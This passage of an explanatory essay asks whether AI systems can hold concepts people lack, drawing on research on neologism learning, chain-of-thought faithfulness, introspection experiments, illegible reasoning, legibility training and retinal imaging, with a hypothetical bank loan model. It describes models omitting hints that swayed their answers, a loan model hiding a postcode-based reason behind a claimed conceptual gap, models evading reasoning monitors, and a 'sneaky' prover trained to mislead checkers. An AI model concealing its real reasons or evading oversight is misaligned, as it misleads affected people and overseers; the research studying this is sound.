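Go players shorten their conversations with terms such as "shoulder hit", the name for the type of move AlphaGo played. Hewitt and colleagues want people to coin neologisms, or new words, for concepts that they and machines don't yet share. They argue that a word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, which discourages both vague summaries of a model and descriptions of every weight. People can also combine words. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", and someone who had learned a word for what a model counts as a good answer could ask for a good answer that is also short. Hewitt and colleagues accept, though, that having a name for a concept doesn't by itself give people an understanding of it.

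To show how such words could work, Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model new ones. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers added one new word with its own embedding and put the word into requests, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then adjusted only the new embedding until the model became more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

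One word concerned length. When the researchers asked a Gemma model in ordinary English for an answer of between 600 and 1,000 words, it never complied on the questions they tested. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with the new word, it complied far more often. Another word stood for diversity. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number even after 100 guesses, compared with 69% after ten random guesses. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied much more.

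In both demonstrations, a machine learns a *human* concept. They show that a new word can convey a concept to a machine, but not that people can learn anything from such a word, so they have no bearing on premise 3.

In a third demonstration, which went from machine to human, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers out of five, then trained a word to produce answers like those Gemma had scored highly. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, the model refused on safety grounds. Someone reading these answers could learn that Gemma tends to give refusals low marks, which is useful but requires no new concept.

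### When the model defines the word

A new word would be more useful for teaching if the model could define it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each, and then asked the model to define each word. It had never seen a description of any of the concepts. For the word trained on deliberately wrong answers, it described incomplete, incoherent replies, "like a digital shrug".

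A model might invent such a definition, so the researchers tested it with a method they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in a request with the model's description and measured whether this changed the answers in the same way as the word did. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| What the new word stands for | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
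|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions mostly work well, and far better than single words. The exception is the frequent use of "like", which is perhaps the easiest of the seven concepts to explain to a person. The model had clearly learned to do this, but its description recovered less than a third of the effect.

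Plug-in evaluation also measures how a description affects a model, not whether a person would learn the right thing from it. For example, when Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity and people would not.

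The concept behind the odd use of "lack" is brevity, and people can learn this usage as soon as somebody measures what it does. The same paper includes a harder case, a word trained to produce answers to which a stronger model would assign higher probability. Examples alone generally failed to teach the small model this concept. Training a word for it alongside words for shorter answers and for answers with numbers worked better. This concept is much closer to a machine concept than brevity or flattery is, and it would be a good one to try teaching to people.

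### The same lesson with loan files

The bank could adapt the chess experiment, though it can't ask its credit network to define a word, because the network has no vocabulary. Its engineers would collect past files in which the deciding pattern was active and similar files in which it was not. Loan officers would guess which files in a first batch belonged to each group, study the correct answers and then sort a new batch. A second group of officers would study files chosen at random, to show whether any improvement came from learning the pattern or just from practice with the network's decisions.

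AlphaZero's moves win games, so a grandmaster has good reason to trust them. But the pattern the bank's network found might be a mistake, and officers could learn to reproduce it perfectly without making better loans, so the bank would have to check separately whether the pattern predicted defaults. The same problem arises in medicine, for example when doctors try to learn what a network detects in photographs of the retina.

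If the first group clearly did better on the fresh files, the bank could no longer claim that people are unable to learn the distinction. If it didn't, the bank could try more files, more time or more experienced officers before drawing a conclusion. Even if the officers learned the distinction, the applicant would still need an explanation. They might recognise her case without being able to describe what they had recognised, and they couldn't simply show her the files they had learned from, because those belong to other customers.

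## Whether a system's account of its own reasoning can be believed

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network, which can't write, with a language model that reads each application, makes the decision and writes the letter. If the model writes that people have no concept for the deciding factor, it is reporting on its own reasoning. That report is at best a lucky guess unless the model has identified what settled the decision and established that nothing people already understand matches it.

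### Four reasons for the refusal

If the report is true, the model contains a distinction that reliably affects its decisions, and no ordinary fact about applicants separates them in the same way. People who study the distinction would also keep failing to describe it.

The model might instead be unable to inspect the computation that produced the decision. If so, it should predict its own decisions no better than an outsider who has seen the same files, and it might say that people lack the concepts even when the deciding factor was ordinary. The accurate reply would be "I can't tell what decided this", which implies nothing about what people can understand.

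The model might also be repeating a familiar claim. Machines whose thoughts are beyond human understanding are common in science fiction and in commentary on AI, and language models learn from both. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, which models can imitate whether or not they are introspecting. A refusal learned this way would depend more on the wording of the question than on the credit application, so it would be common when the prompt mentioned superhuman intelligence and rare when it asked for a routine credit letter.

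Finally, the reply might conceal a reason that people would reject. Suppose the model decided the application by the applicant's postcode, and postcodes in her city closely follow ethnicity. The model could conceal this without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards replies people approve of could favour a mysterious reply over an unacceptable one. An ordinary fact like the postcode would then predict the decisions, and the model would refuse to explain itself mostly when that fact was embarrassing. Researchers have found that models can sometimes escape monitoring of their written reasoning, so the bank couldn't rule out a hidden reason just by reading what the model wrote.

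### What models leave out

Many language models work towards an answer in a written chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

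Young repeated the test on 12 models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on which hint was used.

| What the hint told the model | Share of switches where the chain of thought acknowledged it |
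|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

In their chains of thought, the models were most open about the stolen answer key, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they concealed whatever people would object to. Their final answers disclosed far less. A rougher count based on keywords found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that nobody asked them what had influenced them, and the answer to a multiple-choice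 question doesn't normally include that. Under either explanation, the applicant would see only the letter, not the chain of thought.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. A second method, which accepts almost any mention of the hint, raises Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for the hint that gives a professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% even on the stricter count, nearly double its 2025 figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

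The newest replication, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, covers 30 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. A researcher ran it using an automated system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and couldn't reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1 either. But that model's rate came close to the published one when Claude 3 Opus, an older model, judged the transcripts instead of Claude Opus 4.8. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but the judge could read only summaries of their reasoning.

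All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researcher dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without help. Perhaps a right hint leads a model to a sound argument, and the model then writes down that argument instead of mentioning the hint. If so, the bank should be especially careful with stated reasons that look good.

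Models also give unreliable accounts when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that some models argued for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked separately whether Y is bigger than X.

People could easily have understood the hints that the models left out, so these omissions are not evidence of missing concepts.

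### Noticing an internal state

Other experiments test whether a model can detect a change to its own activations. In work that Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey recorded the activations that go with a word such as "bread", then added them to a model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and then name the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20% of the time at the best setting. None of the released Claude models falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

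*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma 3 27B. It also tested Gemma after removing the activation pattern linked to refusing requests.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
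|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Qwen's reports are less reliable than its lack of false alarms suggests. At one setting, an injection also led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

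The wrong guesses are more relevant to the bank. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen often detected something unusual without identifying it, then named a concept anyway, much as people sometimes invent reasons for their own choices. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The injected concepts had ordinary names, so a model can detect an internal state and fail to name it even when everybody would understand the name.

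Lindsey also injected random patterns with no known meaning. At high strength, Opus 4.1 detected something in 9 of 100 trials and produced words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", which Lindsey suspects it made up. So if a nameless factor settled the applicant's case, a model of this kind might well give her a familiar but false reason. A refusal is therefore a little more likely to have some other cause. The inference is weak, though, because a random pattern isn't a concept the model has learned to use, and Lindsey had invited the model to name something.

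Training and recent reading also affect what a model reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that Gemma had learned to deny having thoughts, which would explain why detection rose sixfold without the refusal pattern. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%, so the reading made its reports more informative. By contrast, Gemma made up reports when researchers asked it to write a scene in which an AI describes its internal state. A refusal that appeared only in a setting like that would probably be part of the fiction.

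### Whether a model knows more than an observer

A model can also report correctly on itself without inspecting its own workings. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), researchers asked models to write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the models based their answers on the style of the sentence. After writing a "crazy" one, a model usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and a different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text. A model has privileged access to its own workings only if it can judge them better than an observer who has just the text.

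Studies disagree about whether models can predict or explain their own behaviour better than an outside observer can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models predicted their own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that models' explanations of themselves contain information that an outside observer lacks. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations, edited the prompts and recorded whether the behaviour changed. They then trained two small models to predict these results, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model was as accurate about the other as the other was about itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes the overall evidence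 as mixed.

Training can improve what models say about their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Llama model to describe what its internal features respond to. The model scored 76.2 on a scale where 100 means full agreement with an existing description. A method that used no training scored 40.1, and copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. A Qwen model trained to explain the same Llama features scored 70.3, but two close relatives of the Llama model did as well as the model itself. The Llama model's advantage over Qwen may therefore come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

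Li and colleagues trained models on descriptions in ordinary English, which is a problem when a system claims that people lack the concepts to understand its reasoning. A feature that nobody could describe would have no correct description to learn from, so training like this might teach a model to give every feature a familiar label.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment closer to lending. Researchers trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option, then asked how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models gave informative answers, and further training improved their reports about preferences they already had. A lending model might be able to report how heavily it weighed debt and income. But the researchers supplied the list of attributes, so the experiment did not test whether the models could report a factor that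 has no name.

### Chains of thought that people can't read

Some chains of thought contain passages that make no sense to people. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, used words such as "marinade" and "vantage" in odd ways. There are at least three ways to read such passages, so they may not be direct evidence of concepts that people lack.

Words used oddly in a model's reasoning might be a private shorthand. Training often rewards a model only for the right final answer, so nothing stops it from giving a word a new meaning. The idea behind the word could still be ordinary, such as "check the previous step".

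William Merrill, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, says there is no guarantee that a chain of thought means anything. A model could produce useless words because training happened to reward length or novelty, or because the words did no harm, so training didn't remove them.

The remaining possibility is a real conceptual gap, where the text carries a distinction that no readable text can replace.

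A strange passage in a model's reasoning could be filler, shorthand, or an idea that people lack the concepts for. Researchers could test which it is by altering the passage and letting the model continue. If they delete the passage and accuracy doesn't fall, it was filler. If accuracy falls but a plain paraphrase restores it, the passage was shorthand. If only the original passage preserves accuracy, a conceptual gap becomes more plausible. Researchers would also have to try meaningless text of the same length, since any additional words allow extra computation, which might itself help the model.

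The best-known study of unreadable reasoning doesn't settle whether accuracy falls. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), a researcher who writes as Jozdien gave DeepSeek-R1 an average illegibility score of 4.30, where higher means harder to read. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the experiment with a different company hosting the model, and the score fell to 2.28. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the least readable text. Much of the gibberish therefore probably came from a faulty installation. Jozdien accepts that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence, but still thinks its other experiments suggest that the unreadable text was of some use to the models.

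*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* describes experiments in which researchers deliberately trained small models in ways that might make their reasoning strange. When they made word choice more random during training on school maths problems, words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" began to appear in the middle of solutions, and the same words turned up in several independent runs. The reasoning needed for the answer stayed readable, and the researchers judged that the odd words contributed nothing to it. When they rewarded a model for differing from its original version, it solved the problem normally and then added hundreds of punctuation marks. They also tried to make models compress their reasoning by limiting its length, but found no good examples of text that was both unreadable and useful.

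When the researchers asked the models what the strange tokens meant, they got no explanation connected to the text. "I can't explain this" would have been an accurate reply, but adding that people lack the concept would have been wrong, because there was apparently nothing to explain. But these were small models under artificial conditions. One commenter on the study expects that a model trained for longer would learn to make some use of the gibberish because it was there.

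### Tests for a claimed conceptual gap

A test of the bank model's refusal to explain itself should begin with cases where the answer is known. Engineers could train a copy of the model to reject applicants for an ordinary reason, such as a recent change of address, and ask it to explain those rejections. If the copy's output is still that people have no concept for the deciding factor, the original model's refusal is very weak evidence that they lack one. If the copy gives the change of address as the reason, the original refusal deserves further testing.

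| Test | What passing would show | What failing would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sort new files by the unnamed factor | The model can apply a stable distinction, though perhaps a familiar one | The model can't apply the factor that it claims to have used |
| Predict its own decisions | It knows something about how it decides, and has privileged access if it beats an outside model | It doesn't know its own decision process well enough to support the refusal |
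| Give contrasting examples | It can isolate the factor, and people have material to learn from | Its account of what matters is wrong or too vague |
| Teach the factor to another model | The factor is a pattern that can be learned, not noise | The factor is noise, the lesson was poor or the pupil was too weak |
| Submit to internal checks | The factor affects the decision, and the report depends on the factor | The report doesn't come from whatever decided the case |

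The sorting test should include files of people the model rejected for other reasons. Otherwise, the model could pass just by separating rejections from acceptances. The model should also sort the same files twice, in separate conversations, so testers can see whether the groups stay the same.

To test self-prediction, the bank could ask the model whether it would have accepted the woman with two fewer late payments, then change her file and run the model again to check. For comparison, an outside model should be asked to predict the same results from the same information. Passing this test would also count against premise 4, since the applicant can act on such predictions.

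Contrasting examples are pairs of files that are as similar as possible, except that only one shows the factor. Models aren't good at producing them. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to offer either a change so large that it obviously reverses the decision or a small change that doesn't reverse it. Asking them to predict their own response first didn't help much. A model's failure to produce a good pair is therefore weak evidence that the factor doesn't exist, and testers may do better to build the pairs themselves.

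Karvonen and colleagues give an example of how much comparing two versions of the same code can reveal. Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but made the mistake only once in 30 when the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The misleading names caused the mistake, which is an explanation anyone can understand.

The teaching test would follow the plan for the loan officers' lesson, with the first model sorting the files and a second model as the pupil. The test is more informative if the first model then has to teach in words alone. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a related method, in which a weaker model tries to continue a stronger model's reasoning from a partial text. If a pupil could learn the factor from a written description, even after someone paraphrased it, the description would contain much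 of what the letter said nobody could explain. People should then try to use the description too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's next answers with and without its explanation, and the bank could run the same test with loan officers.

Checks of a model's internals have to change its activations as well as read them. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, and none helped it predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. When engineers suppress a pattern they suspect of driving a decision, they should check whether the model's report changes along with the decision. A report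 that stays the same regardless of what happens inside the model can't be based on it.

A model that was concealing its use of postcode could pass all five tests. It could sort files by postcode, predict its decisions, construct pairs and teach another model, and an internal check would confirm that the pattern mattered. To tell concealment from a real gap in people's concepts, testers would have to compare the sorted files with every ordinary fact they could find, including facts the bank never meant the model to use. If postcode reproduced the groups, the model's reason for refusing would be false. If no ordinary fact reproduced them, and people still couldn't describe the groups after a serious attempt, the testers would have provisional evidence for premises 1 and 2. They would have evidence for premise 3 only if people also failed to learn the distinction from the examples.

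The applicant can't run any of these tests because she doesn't have the model or other customers' files. The bank has both, but it may prefer the system's refusal to an explanation, so an outside examiner would be better placed to run them.

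## Cases from mathematics and medicine

People have sometimes had a correct result for years before anyone could explain it. In some cases they lacked a concept, in others the explanation was too long to follow, and in others nobody had finished working it out. In its answer, the bank assumes that its own case is one where people lack a concept.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that he needed only four colours to ensure that no two neighbouring counties shared one. He asked his brother whether this was true of every map. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes how Haken and Kenneth Appel of the University of Illinois proved in 1976 that it was, with substantial help from a computer.

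1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. That map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a fixed list of nearly 1,500.
3. If a map that contains one of these arrangements needs five colours, then some smaller map needs five colours too.
4. But the map in step 1 was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

Appel and Haken did most of step 2 by hand. A computer spent more than a thousand hours on step 3, working through possible colourings around each arrangement. A patient child could follow any one of these colourings, so the obstacle is a complexity gap.

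The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read through all of it and be convinced. Nobody had surveyed step 3. Mathematicians believed it because of a computer's output, and Tymoczko compared this to relying on an experiment. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what the word "proof" means.

Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that anyone who uses a calculation trusts whoever or whatever carried it out. On their view, what Tymoczko noticed had always been true of mathematics. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute to Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that applying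 the distinction differently removes some of the alleged problems.

These replies deal with whether people can be sure that the theorem is true. Later work has made its truth hard to doubt. In the 1990s Robin Thomas and three colleagues published a new proof with only 633 arrangements, though it still needed a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check from beginning to end. But surveying a proof also lets a mathematician see *why* the theorem is true, and neither the replies nor the checks provide that understanding. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas wrote in 1998 that the result was "not yet fully understood". Some undiscovered concept might shorten the argument to a few pages, or there might be no short argument.

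### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed logical rules. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does this. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

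The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude shows how much a certificate covers. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics say that the proof meets four criteria:

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
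3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly this statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof also relies on no additional unproven assumptions. This matters because a proof with its conclusion hidden among its assumptions could pass a checker.

Programs can do almost all of this, but people have to check the first criterion, because a proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians meant by it. Experts had already examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library. For a new result with new definitions, someone would have to do that work first, and a mistake could result in a valid proof of a theorem other than the intended one.

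The certificate also leaves out why the result is true. Techno-Science reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as "presenting the world with a complete argument before having mastered" much of the mathematics around it. Someone who translates a proof into formal code by hand has to work out why each step holds and often understands the proof better afterwards, but nobody gets that benefit when a model writes the code.

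The obvious obstacle is the proof's length. It's too early to say whether it also contains a concept that people lack, but Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a reason to expect familiar material. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, she called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created.

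A readable paper doesn't necessarily explain the formal proof that comes with it. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have one argument that a computer has checked and another that they can try to read. The paper may be sound, but it doesn't faithfully explain why the code works.

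### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

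OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected the other two, and reports that the company revised 14 more. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found in the first day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the proofs that have no Lean version and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

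Mathematicians disagree about how readable the manuscripts are. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

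An expert might fail to follow a manuscript because its argument is wrong, its writing is bad, its proof is very long, or it depends on a new idea. Only the last would be a conceptual gap. The withdrawn papers show that some arguments were wrong. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that researchers found nonsensical explanations and formulas in other papers, which suggests bad writing or further errors. A Lean proof can show that a result is true, but the Navier–Stokes case is a reason not to assume that it also confirms the argument in the manuscript.

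The best candidate for a conceptual gap is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had removed technical difficulties from his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Mathematicians had been studying it for less than two months and had not yet verified it. That unfinished work would explain any lack of understanding at least as well as a missing concept would.

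OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is public, outsiders can't understand it because they haven't seen it, and they can't check whether anything else would stop them.

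### Training a model to be checkable

OpenAI researchers found that a model could write unreadable solutions to problems that children can solve. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less heavily trained model.

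One of the problems is to find the age of a girl's father, who is five times as old as she is. Everyone judging the answer understood age and multiplication. Unreadable reasoning is therefore weak evidence that people lack the concepts to follow it, even when the answers are right.

To make the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round had three steps:

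1. The researchers trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again.

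Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. However, the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final scores at about 60% for the prover and 80% for rewarding correct answers alone.

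The method also produced a model that was good at misleading people. People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't get better at resisting tricks. The method requires problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it on only one set of them.

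Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of the model. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer without knowing how the model reached it, so it is a justification. If the bank trained its language model to write legible solutions, the applicant might receive a letter that was easy to check but left out what actually decided her case.

The original researchers suspected that the trade-off looked worse than it is because they had asked one model both to solve the problem and to write the readable solution. Kim and Lee instead trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them.

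| Model in Kim and Lee's experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver, with a second model rewriting its solutions | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The rewriting barely reduced accuracy. But the models were small, and Kim and Lee say that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They call a rewritten solution "faithful" if it gives the solver's final answer, as 99.8% of them did. That is a much weaker test than matching the solver's steps, since the second model could support the same answer with an entirely different argument.

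### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

All these methods depend on an argument that somebody could write down. Kirchner and colleagues point out that people easily recognise a face but struggle to say how they know whose it is. Similarly, a network that classifies medical images outputs a label without an argument for it.

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the centre of sharp vision). Ophthalmologists had no way to tell a patient's sex from such a picture. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could predict it with an AUROC of 0.97. This score is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. *Learning from small data* notes that automated analysis had picked up patient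 attributes that people had thought were not present or detectable in these images.

Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close, with an AUROC of 0.93. Their network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from the collection it was trained on and 78.6% of those from a separate eye hospital. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained networks on a varied group of patients and got lower scores with photographs, though using three-dimensional scans of the retina improved the results.

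| Study | What it used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | Photographs | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | Photographs | 0.93 |
| Munk and colleagues | Photographs of a varied group of patients | 0.80 |
| Munk and colleagues | Three-dimensional scans of a varied group of patients | 0.90 |

The distinction is therefore real, though how accurately a network makes it depends on the patients. Korot and colleagues suspect that their network relies partly on the fovea because, on the hospital's photographs, it did worse when that region was diseased.

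Other researchers looked for cues that people could measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study of young adults by the same group. That study used a simple statistical formula to combine known features, such as the angles of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, and reached an AUROC of 0.78. Women's retinas appeared greener and bluer on average, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

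Ophthalmologists had the concepts of an artery, an oval and a colour long before 2018, but they didn't know that these features differ between men and women. So at least part of what seemed mysterious was a missing fact about familiar things, which is much easier to supply than a missing concept. If the bank's network had found that applicants who pay their bills on certain days default more often, a loan officer might be just as surprised but could understand the finding at once.

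These cues probably don't account for everything the networks use, since 0.78 is well below 0.93. The comparison is rough because the studies examined different people. No study has shown whether the rest of the gap comes from many more weak cues of the same ordinary kind, from combinations that the formula couldn't represent, or from something nobody has described.

It is also unclear how well people can learn to do what the networks do. Measuring a vessel's angle and entering it into a formula is different from recognising the pattern by eye, and published results of teaching people to recognise it are hard to find. A lesson in this could follow the plan for the loan officers, and would test premise 3 better than waiting to see whether somebody explains the networks.

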